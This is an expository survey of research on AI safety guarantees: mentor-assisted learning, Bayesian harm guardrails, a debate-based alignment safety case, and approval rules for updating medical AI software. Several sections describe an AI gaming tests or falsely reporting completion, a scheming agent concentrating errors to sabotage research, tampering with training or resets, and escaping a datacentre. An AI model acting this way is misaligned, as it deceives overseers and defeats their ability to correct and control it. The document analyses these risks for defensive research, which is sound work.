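### Learning when a mistake may be the last

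An agent cannot learn by trial and error which actions are fatal. In the 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know which is which before it acts, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help or prior knowledge.

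*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore lets the agent consult a mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

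Sublinear regret, the usual goal in learning theory, is far too weak when mistakes cannot be undone. A regret of √T over a million steps is 1,000. If that regret came from a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at every step, the agent's chance of surviving them all would be about e^(−1,000). Even if total regret stopped growing, some chance of catastrophe would remain.

The goal must therefore be a total extra risk that approaches zero as T grows. This is possible even though risk can only accumulate during a run, because the agent is given T in advance and can be more careful throughout a longer run.

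Plaut and colleagues prove that in general the agent cannot both survive and become independent. In their worst case, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into small sections, and in each section one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so advice about one section doesn't help in the next.

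Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. It gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of these. With the slope that the proof allows, the dangerous action carries a risk of at most 0.005%. Averaged over right and wrong guesses, the risk per step in the unadvised sections is 0.00125%. Over 900,000 steps, these risks add up to about 11, so the agent has roughly a one in 77,000 chance of surviving, while the mentor is certain to survive.

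The general theorem works the same way. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, we can always choose a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. The agent then gets no advice in most sections, and the total risk still grows without limit. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though each step is nearly safe.

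### When an agent can stop asking

The agent can do much better if what it learns in one situation also applies elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that copying what the mentor did in another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the mentor's choice in the current situation, by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For instance, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a similar 3.1 mm spot. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distance.

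This condition alone is not enough, since the worst case with the 10,000 sections also satisfies it. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. If the mentor switches from one action to the other at some threshold, the VC dimension is 1. In the worst case above, it equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

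A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are reasonably spread out, so that no adversary can precisely target the agent's weak points. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition.

The algorithm follows an ordinary learning method, which assigns weights to the candidate policies and updates them when the mentor responds. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the proposed action in a similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. The regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

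How fast they do so depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the later paper, both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows what this rate means for the questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question when T is one million | Steps needed to reduce the share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
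| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

Images and text have far more than ten dimensions, so for them the theorem guarantees little independence in any realistic run. Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions. They suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could help, because it would not have to learn everything by asking questions.

The 2025 paper also extends the result from survival to reward. Many earlier guarantees measure only how well the agent continues from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as successful, because none of its remaining actions is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor run separately from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell has a regret of almost T. They prove that if the total extra risk is at most R, the loss of reward is at most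 (T + 1)R. If R vanishes, so does the average loss per step, even though the agent starts with no safe policy and is never reset.

All these results are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor is unlikely to survive a long run, the theorem doesn't guarantee the agent a much better chance. Plaut and colleagues say that if an application has no mentor who is nearly always safe, it may be better to avoid that application. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, and reliable methods for this do not yet exist. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it will act without asking the mentor.

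### A risk limit for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard that needs no mentor during the run. A *guardrail* estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. Since nobody knows the true probability, the guardrail calculates the risk under many theories of how the world works. It weights each theory by how well the theory fits the observations so far, and uses the highest risk under any plausible theory.

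This estimate is safe as long as the true theory remains among the plausible ones. If the weights follow the rules of Bayesian probability, the inverse of the true theory's weight is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting value. If there are 1,024 theories with equal starting weights and δ is 5%, the guardrail can safely ignore theories with a weight below about 0.005%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, such a guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action.

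The guarantee on the estimates has no time limit, but each permitted action may still carry a risk of up to C. Bengio and colleagues calculate that with a 10% risk of death per action, the chance of death within 25 actions is about 93%. In general, the total risk over T actions can be nearly δ + CT when this sum is small, because δ is counted only once but C is added for every action. To keep CT below 1% over a million actions, C must be below about one in 100 million.

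A fixed threshold also wastes some of the permitted risk. Most actions may carry far less risk than C, while a few valuable ones slightly exceed it. A total risk budget, like the harm budget for updates, would avoid this because each action would use only its own estimated risk.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simple game with ten actions and up to 25 steps, in which the agent dies if a reward exceeds a certain value. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. A guardrail given the true probabilities prevented nearly all deaths when C was small, but many agents died when C was 0.1. When another guardrail included very unlikely theories, it rejected almost every action, so most deaths were prevented but agents earned little reward. When it included only the most likely theories, it rejected few actions and agents often died. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as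 a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories.

The game had few enough theories for the guardrail to consider each one. For a real AI system, the set of theories would have to include a correct account of everything relevant to harm, and a neural network would have to estimate their weights. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop the agent from finding actions whose risk the network underestimates. With a threshold of one in 100 million, the network would have to distinguish permitted actions from those with a one in a million risk, which is 100 times the limit.

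## The low-stakes argument in alignment and the safety case built on it

An agent that can make a fatal mistake may need constant access to a mentor. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an easier case, the *low-stakes* setting, in which a small number of decisions cannot do much damage. In this setting, a developer who keeps retraining a model on the right objective can tolerate mistakes, because the total harm should grow more slowly than the number of decisions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds on this argument. Its training objective is imperfect, so its bound on total harm grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The safety case works only if the mistakes cannot combine into something worse.

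### A loss for each decision

A setting is low-stakes if we care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than the time its developer needs to collect data and retrain it. This excludes situations where AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

Suppose a model makes T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected total value if the model outputs y at step t and an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend, makes every later decision. A single decision can change this value by at most ρ. The retraining delay k is the number of decisions the model makes before training can respond to any one of them. The model can therefore do about ρk of damage before a correction takes effect.

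If the model outputs y_t where an aligned model would have output y*_t, the loss from that decision is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t). The value that remains after one decision is, on average, the value from which the next decision starts, so the terms in between cancel:

[U₁(y*₁) − U₁(y₁)] + ⋯ + [U_T(y*_T) − U_T(y_T)] = U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T)

The right-hand side is the value of behaving well throughout minus the value the model actually achieves. Suppose a model does a company's purchasing, and an aligned model would earn 100. If the first decision lowers the achievable total to 97, the second to 96 and the third to 92, the losses are 3, 1 and 4, which add up to 8. The loss of 3 already includes any trouble the first decision causes later, such as years of late deliveries from a bad supplier.

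The developer now has an ordinary online learning problem, with a loss of at most ρ per decision. For convex losses, gradient descent has regret of order √T over T decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss of O(ρk√T), which allows for the size of the losses and the delay. With k = 10, and ignoring the constant factor, the total is 10,000ρ after a million decisions, an average of 1% of ρ per decision. After 100 million decisions, the average is 0.1% of ρ.

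The developer does not have to foresee every situation in which the model might fail. If users start asking new kinds of questions, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining on those questions should correct it and limit the total loss. The developer still has to find an objective that measures the losses correctly. Nobody can calculate U_t exactly, since the consequences of a decision may take years to appear. Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting mainly to study this problem separately.

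He also warned that the setting can still be very dangerous. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, AI systems could cause ruin if people did not understand what the steps were doing. The √T bound would not protect against this, because the losses would not show up in an objective based on human judgement.

### Debate as an imperfect objective

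A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a hypothetical AI agent that is slightly better than people at AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model gives developers advice but cannot run code, and would need its own similar safety case.

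The developers train the agent through *debate*. Two AI systems argue over a question, such as whether a proposed step in an experiment is right, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, assesses the arguments. Examining every argument and counterargument would take too long, so the debaters break the answer into subclaims and follow a single line of argument until they reach a claim simple enough to judge. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though it follows only one path. Debate is meant to make honesty the best strategy, because an equally capable opponent can expose a lie that the judge would have missed.

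This fails if neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, with a subclaim for each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, just one subclaim may be false, and neither debater may be able to work out which. An opponent who has to attack a single subclaim will usually pick a true one. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead lets the opponent assign a probability to each subclaim. The opponent could give each one 99%, which is consistent with one of the hundred being false. The sketch relies on this protocol, which requires that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. If they would, the protocol returns no answer.

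The safety case depends on four claims. The first is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. The second is that an agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that continued training during deployment, with debate on every action and retraining every k steps, keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit ε. The fourth is that the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

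Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. Human judges may be systematically wrong, and more training would then reinforce their mistakes. The agent might also deliberately avoid trying strategies that the developers would want to reward, and developers can't yet reliably rule this out.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases more generally for justifying a finished system at release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. The debate case partly meets this criticism because it rests mainly on how the developers train the agent and keep training it.

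### When the error rate takes over

With a perfect objective, the agent would have Christiano's bound of O(ρk√T). With an objective that is wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The first term is the loss due to learning. The second is the loss due to learning from a faulty objective, and further training cannot remove this loss. The table gives both terms for k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, in units of ρ and with the hidden constants set to 1.

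| Decisions T | Cost of learning, k√T | Cost of the faulty objective, ε′T | Sum per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.101 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 10 million | 0.0011 |

The two terms are equal when T = (k/ε′)², which here is 100 million. Beyond that, the linear term is larger, and the average loss per decision settles near 0.001ρ instead of approaching zero. If the developers retrained after every decision, the linear term would become larger after one million decisions, but only because the loss from learning would be ten times smaller. To reduce the linear term, they need better judging.

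A popular chatbot that answers billions of queries a day would pass 100 million decisions within hours. The research agent would take about 137 years to do so at 1,000 actions per run and two runs a day. For the agent, the harm done during learning therefore matters more than the linear term, and the more urgent danger is that several errors in one run combine to do serious damage.

### How many bad actions a disaster takes

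Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They consider three such outcomes: false research results, malicious code hidden in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the datacentre. They work out the argument only for false results. Since nobody can tell where the judging fails, they assume each error does as much damage as possible.

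Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.001, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The agent then makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million, and the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 runs is about one in 9,000.

The calculation counts errors from zero in every run. If the agent could continue in one run what it had begun in another, its errors would add up across runs, reaching ten after about ten runs, or five days. The safety case therefore needs isolated runs, so the developers reset the agent and the datacentre each time.

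A reset may not isolate the runs completely. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that different copies might arrive at the same plan without communicating because they are the same system. The finished papers also leave the datacentre, and developers may base later questions on them. Z can also change, because continued training may make the agent more capable, so sabotage that once took ten bad actions might later take three.

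### Regret theorems and real networks

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem behind Christiano's √T bound does not apply to them. He acknowledged this but replied that if training cannot find the best parameters, aligned and unaligned models both suffer, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. He thought experience with retraining neural networks was consistent with a √T bound of this kind. His reply assumes that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which he said any satisfactory alignment method would have to explain anyway.

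The theoretical gap remains. Resolution, a nonprofit that members of the institute's alignment team helped found in 2026, aims to prove theorems under stated assumptions about training, and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not aim to prove that neural networks will converge safely. It also warns that even if honest play is the best strategy in debate, debate is useless if practical training never reaches that strategy.

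*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that the total regret of one common training method stays below a constant however many rounds are run, which is a much stronger bound than √T. In each round, the model gives several answers to a prompt and a person picks the best one. The developer then fits a reward model to all the choices so far. To get the next version of the language model, the developer multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(ηR) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here R is the estimated reward, and η controls how strongly it counts.

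Kang assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin, so small errors in the estimated rewards do not change which answer ranks first. Larger errors become exponentially less likely as data accumulate, so their probabilities have a finite sum. The proof also requires that prompts always come from the same distribution, that people's choices follow the assumed formula, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the developer finds the best-fitting candidate every time. Real training is unlikely to meet all these conditions.

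The constant can be very large. Suppose people compare two answers at a time, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and η = 1. Suppose also that, on the original model's answers, a reward model that picks wrong answers has a prediction loss at least 0.1 higher than the true reward model's. The bound is then more than 400 million times the worst possible loss in a round. In Kang's simulation, regret levelled off far sooner, after about 100 rounds, but the model had only six possible answers.

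This regret also leaves out some of the harm that users would experience. It counts only the answer with the highest estimated reward, whereas the model in the training loop samples its answers. Suppose the original model gives a good and a bad answer equally often, the good one has a reward higher by 1, and η = 3. Even with perfectly estimated rewards, the model gives the bad answer 4.7% of the time. Those bad answers keep accumulating, at about 47,000 per million answers, after Kang's regret has stopped growing. The "true" reward is also defined as whatever explains people's choices, so if people consistently prefer a harmful answer, giving it adds no regret.

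### Accurate rewards and bad policies

The safety case also needs ε′ to be the error rate on the outputs the trained policy produces. Suppose a reward model judges 99.9% of a set of test answers correctly, but gives its highest score to a rare kind of harmful answer that makes up the other 0.1%. A policy trained to maximise the score may learn to give that harmful answer every time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, published in 2025, calls this an *error-regret mismatch*.

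It proves that a sufficiently low expected error on the test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, because training moves the policy towards answers rare in the data. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original model does not always prevent this.

Kang's result is compatible with this, because the reward model's error does not stay fixed in Kang's loop. The developer keeps collecting choices about the model's latest answers. The loop also keeps the probability of every answer within a constant factor of its original value, about 7.4 if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and η = 1, so no answer disappears from the data. Enough data will reveal a mistake if the true reward is among the candidates, but otherwise some error may remain however much data the developer collects.

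For the debate case, developers therefore cannot rely on a single test-set measurement of ε′, because it has to hold for the actions the agent takes after training has changed its behaviour. Debating every action during deployment provides fresh data on those actions, but it does not help if the judges make the same mistake each time.

### A thousand failures in a row

A bound on total regret does not determine when the losses occur. With k = 10 and a hidden constant of 1, a model could make 990,000 perfect decisions and then fail 10,000 times in a row, losing ρ each time, without exceeding the bound for a million decisions. A long run of good decisions therefore does not guarantee that the next one will be good. It may even leave more room for failure, because the model has not yet used up the regret the bound allows.

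One reply is that the bound holds for any sequence of inputs. If it allows at most 1,000 complete failures on a task, then at least one of 1,001 attempts must not be a complete failure. This argument works for tasks that a developer can easily repeat, but a change in the inputs after release may still cause failures that never appeared in training.

A more general reply is that, under the low-stakes assumption, even the whole run of failures is tolerable if ρ is small enough. In practice, retraining would hopefully also end the run long before the 10,000th failure. But both replies depend on the developer's ability to keep retraining. If the agent uses its first few failures to disable the training process, those failures were not low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that a full safety case may need evidence that the agent will not tamper with training.

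They also expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those, they suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent carries one out. This might reduce errors, but a missed error could still be catastrophic.

### Errors that occur together

The figure of one in nine million depends on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that makes ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others has the same average error rate of 0.001, but it would succeed at sabotage in one run out of ten. A scheming agent, which secretly pursues its own goals, would have a strong reason to concentrate its errors like this.

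Buhl and colleagues propose to calculate the risk from a probability distribution over ε instead of a single value. To cover this case, the distribution would have to describe the error rate within individual runs, which is harder to estimate than the long-run average. As another safeguard, a separately trained checker debates each finished paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate misses a false paper 10% of the time, five independent debates will all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But five debates may be no better than one if the debates all depend on the same mistaken belief.

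Errors can occur together even if no model is scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three of the debate sketch's four, considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. The agents share weights and training data, and their human reviewers share biases. Training on human approval makes this worse, because it leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

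Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 1% chance that this theory is false and invalidates all ten, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 1%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of uncertain evidence that are connected in hidden ways like this.

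They also cast doubt on how far the low-stakes assumption applies to AI research. An error in a paper about data caching might waste a week, but one in a safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake, and later research could not undo that. Under the plan, each generation of agents helps to assess the next, so this risk recurs with every generation.

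Current models' error rates on the hardest tasks are also far above 0.001. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from spring 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but research agents will also work on questions where checking is much harder.

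### Harmless choices that add up to harm

Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, three changes to a program might open a security hole only in combination. Christiano's accounting assigns no loss to the first two changes, because an aligned model would not make the third, and assigns the whole loss to the third. The total is correct, but ρ has to be large enough to cover the loss from that third change, so a setting made up of small, routine decisions may not be low-stakes.

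A judge who examines each change separately may approve all three. The measured error rate would then be zero, and a limit on the number of individually bad actions would not prevent the harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they are working on a remedy called *unexploitable search*, which Pfau and others at the institute presented later in May 2025.

The remedy applies to tasks with many equally good solutions, where a misaligned model could keep choosing the ones that serve a hidden goal. To prevent this, the developers train the model in a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a test for harmful answers, and Alice then answers the question. If Bob's test does not flag her answer, she wins. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that his test does not flag. Because Alice doesn't know the test, she does better by being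 unpredictable. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose at random among all high-scoring answers.

If at least half of those answers are harmless, so are at least half of Alice's. One critic objected that this still rewards harmful answers up to half the time, and that Bob could choose tests that flag harmless ones. Pfau replied that the main aim is to stop separate answers from serving the same hidden goal. If a plan needs 20 specific choices, each between two equally good options, random choice completes it only about once in a million attempts. Random choice does not help if a single harmful answer is enough to cause the harm.

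It is unclear whether the game works with realistic computing power. Pfau suggested training a model to write insecure code and then checking whether the game brings the rate of insecure code back to normal, but he did not report such a test in his posts up to June 2026. The critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a skilled person would write, which would discourage many strange choices directly. That method needs people who can still do the model's work, and the institute's researchers did not want to assume such people would be available.

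## Approving model updates one at a time: simulations and rules

A developer who keeps retraining a deployed model must repeatedly decide whether a new version may replace the current one. If each new version only has to be nearly as good as the one in use, a long series of approved versions can become much worse. In simulations of medical software, a rule that compared each new version with all previously approved versions prevented this decline, but it delayed good updates. It also limited wrong approvals only within each period, so their total can still grow. Medical regulators and AI companies mostly compare new versions with a reference that stays fixed between full reviews and may change at each review.

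### How bio-creep arose in drug trials

When an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug doesn't have to cure more patients, because it may be cheaper or have fewer side effects. A *non-inferiority trial* therefore tests only whether any drop in the cure rate is smaller than a chosen margin. Researchers subtract the existing drug's cure rate from the new drug's and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the new drug passes when the whole interval lies above −5 points.

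Suppose the old drug cures 80% of patients and the new one 78%, and 2,000 patients receive each. The new drug then passes about 64% of the time. Approving it is correct because the 2-point loss is within the 5-point margin, and a drug that was 5 points worse would pass only 2.5% of the time. But if each new drug becomes the reference for the next trial, ten correct approvals that each lose 2 points bring the cure rate down to 60%. If 60% of patients would have recovered on a placebo, the tenth replacement is useless.

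In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether the same thing could happen to medical software. They consider the risk greater for software because a manufacturer can change it quickly and cheaply, and can look at the results for earlier versions before designing the next one.

### Proposals that slowly get worse

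The simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. A new version is acceptable relative to an older one if it is at most 5 percentage points worse on each measure and better on at least one.

In each round, the manufacturer proposes a new version, and new patient data arrive to test it. Feng and colleagues compared policies that approve everything, approve nothing, or test each proposal against the last approved version, the original, or all earlier approved versions. The tests against a single version allow an unacceptable proposal a 5% chance of passing, while the policy that tests against all earlier approved versions uses an error budget instead.

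In one simulation, the proposals got gradually worse over 200 rounds. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each proposal was therefore acceptable relative to the version in use, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A well-meaning manufacturer might make such proposals by simplifying its software to need fewer inputs. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions.

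| Policy | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the last version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with all earlier versions | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Approving every update always ended with software that was no better than guessing. Comparing each update with the last version was much safer, but the software still lost about 7 points on each measure. Comparing with the original worked about as well here as comparing with all earlier versions.

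If the tests make no errors, both of the safer policies limit the total decline. A version compared with the original can't be more than 5 points below it on either measure. A version compared with all earlier versions must also stay within 5 points of the best value any of them reached on each measure, and it can't be worse than any one of them on both measures at once.

### Quality that rises and then falls

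The original is a poor reference once the software has improved a lot. In a simulation of 100 rounds, the proposals improved for the first 15 rounds, then alternately declined and improved for ten rounds at a time. Once the approved version's sensitivity was well above the original's 69.7%, proposals could get worse and still easily beat the original.

The policy that compared each update with the original model approved about 42 updates and ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%. The policy with the error budget approved about two and ended at 79.9%, because it kept the early gains and rejected the later declines.

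Comparing with the last version did slightly better still, ending at 80.1%, probably because the two measures fell together, so a declining proposal didn't beat the last version on either one. The moving reference is most dangerous when a proposal can gain on one measure while losing on another. For example, a chatbot update might improve coding but make harmful answers slightly more common. An ordinary non-inferiority trial doesn't require any improvement, so the decline can happen there even without such a trade-off.

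### Spending and earning back an error budget

An error budget assigns each proposal its own permitted probability of wrongly passing. Feng and colleagues required these probabilities to add up to at most 20% over a window of 15 rounds, so the expected number of bad approvals in a window is at most 0.2. A proposal's probability counts toward the 20% from the start of its test until the test drops out of the window. With one proposal per round, the permitted probability can average about 1.3% per proposal.

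A proposal must pass a test against every earlier approved version, which could mean dozens of tests. The policy runs them in order from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad proposal only by wrongly passing it on the first test it should fail. The probability of approving a bad proposal is therefore no higher than the probability of that one error, so the policy doesn't have to divide the proposal's share among the tests.

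In the simulation with worsening proposals, this policy made no bad approvals in 50 runs. This is good evidence that it stayed within its 20% limit, but 50 runs are too few to show that bad approvals are very rare. Even if the true rate were about 6% per run, 50 runs could still include no bad approvals.

The limit is also a rate, so the total can grow without bound. An average of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 rounds allows about 133 in 10,000 rounds. These mistakes don't build on one another the way they do in bio-creep, because the next proposal has to match all the earlier approved versions, including the best ones. But patients are exposed to each bad version until a better one passes.

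Another variant of the policy gives the manufacturer extra budget for proving that an update is better than the previous *benchmark*, the last version shown to be better in this way. Two new benchmarks in a window raise the limit from 0.2 to 0.6 bad approvals. Ordinary approvals add no budget, because a manufacturer could otherwise accumulate it by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable relative to each other.

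### What caution costs when the updates are good

In two further simulations, the proposals improved over time. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patients for 40 rounds. In the other, which lasted 20 rounds, each proposal was 4 points better than the version in use. The table gives the average sensitivity over the whole run, so it reflects how long patients waited for improvements.

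| Policy | Growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last version | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all earlier versions | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Approve nothing | 57.4% | 68.2% |

With growing data, every policy that allowed updates ended at 95% or 96%, so the downside of caution was a delay. The error budget was only 1.5 points worse than testing against the last version, but the best policy that ran tests was almost 8 points worse than approving everything. A regulator can't know in advance that all the proposals will be good, but a rule that guards against bad ones clearly does some harm when there are none.

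When improvements are large, delays also slow later progress, because each proposal builds on the last approved version. The chance to earn extra budget raised the average only from 75.3% to 75.7%.

A window of unlimited length would limit the total number of bad approvals, but the policy would never regain any budget it used. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts fully review the model every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

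How much benefit is lost depends on how much data the developer has. If the permitted errors follow the shrinking schedule of Sun and colleagues and add up to 20%, detecting a given improvement with 80% probability takes about three times as much data at the 200th proposal as it does with a permitted error of 1.3%, and five times as much at the 10,000th. A hospital that collects a few hundred confirmed diagnoses a month might have to reject or postpone many good updates, while a chatbot company has far more data to test on from its conversations.

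### When the patients change

These error limits assume that the patients and the data stay the same. Feng and colleagues simulated software whose accuracy rose and fell in cycles, with proposed updates that were always worse on average than the version in use. The error budget still worked when all versions rose and fell together, because a worse version then looked worse at every moment. When the cycles were out of step, a worse version sometimes looked better, and the policy approved an average of 0.8 updates per run.

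Those few approvals left sensitivity at 63.3% at the end of the run, compared with 77.3% for software that was never updated. Part of this gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, since the average gap over the run was about 2.5 points. Feng and colleagues recommend using their policies only if the ranking of versions is reasonably stable.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) handles a changing patient population by letting the software abstain. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, and abstaining always has a fixed loss δ. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, including one that always abstains and one that approves everything. After each round, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ · loss), where λ is the learning rate, so strategies with higher losses lose influence.

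The option to abstain gives the method a standard that doesn't depend on any earlier version. Feng proves that the method can keep the average loss below δ plus a chosen margin, even if the developer's proposals are bad and the patients change in response to the software. The proof requires new, correctly labelled data from the current patients in every round, and a known limit on how much the change in patients can raise any model's loss.

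This bounds the average loss, so the total loss can still grow in proportion to the number of patients. The margin in the simulations was 0.6δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss up to 60% higher than that of always abstaining. In practice the method did better. When it could choose among 12 strategies, it matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four simulations, including one in which the patients changed whenever a rival policy approved an update.

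Feng also tested the method on the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019, with a model that predicted deaths in hospital. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the ten years. Approving every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, and Feng's method gave about 0.08. The method's protection was unnecessary in this test and made the loss slightly higher.

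The decline of the unchanged model is also a problem for rules that compare new versions with the original. If the original gets worse on today's patients, a new version can match it and still be clearly worse than the original was when the regulator approved it. Requiring a set score on current patients avoids this problem.

### What medical regulators compare with

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes future changes to AI software, the tests those changes must pass and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding.

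In its December 2024 guidance, FDA recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. In one example, a manufacturer wants its patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, and the new version's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the *original* device's. The manufacturer should also describe the cumulative effect of all the planned changes.

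A series of small declines therefore shouldn't pass under a single plan if the manufacturer follows these recommendations. The comparison with the original limits the total decline, and the comparison with the last version can reveal a loss of recent gains. However, the guidance doesn't limit the overall chance of error across updates, so the chance of wrongly passing at least one unacceptable version can still grow with the number of updates.

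The reference can also change between plans. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, an older device already legally on sale. If the predicate has a change control plan, the law requires comparing the new device with the version of the predicate from before any changes under the plan. But once FDA clears the changed device in a later application, that device can become a predicate itself.

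Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and its plan allows a loss of 2 points. Its sensitivity falls to 88%, it gets a new clearance, and the manufacturer proposes another plan with the same margin, now measured from 88%. Repeating this could produce bio-creep, though much more slowly. A reviewer could stop the decline at any clearance, and the agency wants to know the device's current performance, but it does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under the old plan were adequate.

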